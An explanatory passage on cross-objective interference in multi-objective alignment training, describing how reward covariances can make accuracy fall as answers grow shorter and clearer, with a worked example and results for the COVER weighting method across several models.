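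Longer training can also reduce performance on an objective that had improved. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, tracked accuracy, brevity and clarity on mathematics problems throughout training. With fixed weights, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B rose to about 0.51 and then fell to 0.36, while its answers became shorter and clearer. Nearly all of the nine existing methods they tested, including MGDA and dynamic reward weighting, showed the same pattern on this model.

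Lu and Jiang explain the decline by how the rewards vary together across the model's current responses. For a small update, an objective improves if responses with a higher weighted total also tend to score higher on that objective. With weights wⱼ, this depends on the sign of

Σ wⱼ · Cov(rᵢ, rⱼ)

where Cov is the covariance and rᵢ is the reward for the objective in question. Suppose accuracy has a variance of 0.04 and a covariance of −0.06 with brevity. At equal weights the sum is 0.5 · 0.04 − 0.5 · 0.06, or −0.01, so the next update should lower accuracy. The covariances change as the model's responses change, so an objective can improve early in training and decline later.

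The paper's own method, COVER, raises an objective's weight when a similar covariance falls below a target. It reduced the drop in accuracy from 0.149 to 0.101, leaving final accuracy at 0.435.

The effect also depends on the model. Most methods improved all three objectives together on Qwen3-1.7B. Among the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, accuracy fell on all except Qwen3-8B, which Lu and colleagues used for their main tests of hypervolume-guided weighting. They found only limited gains on two other 8-billion-parameter models, from the Mistral and Llama families, where answers became shorter but less accurate.
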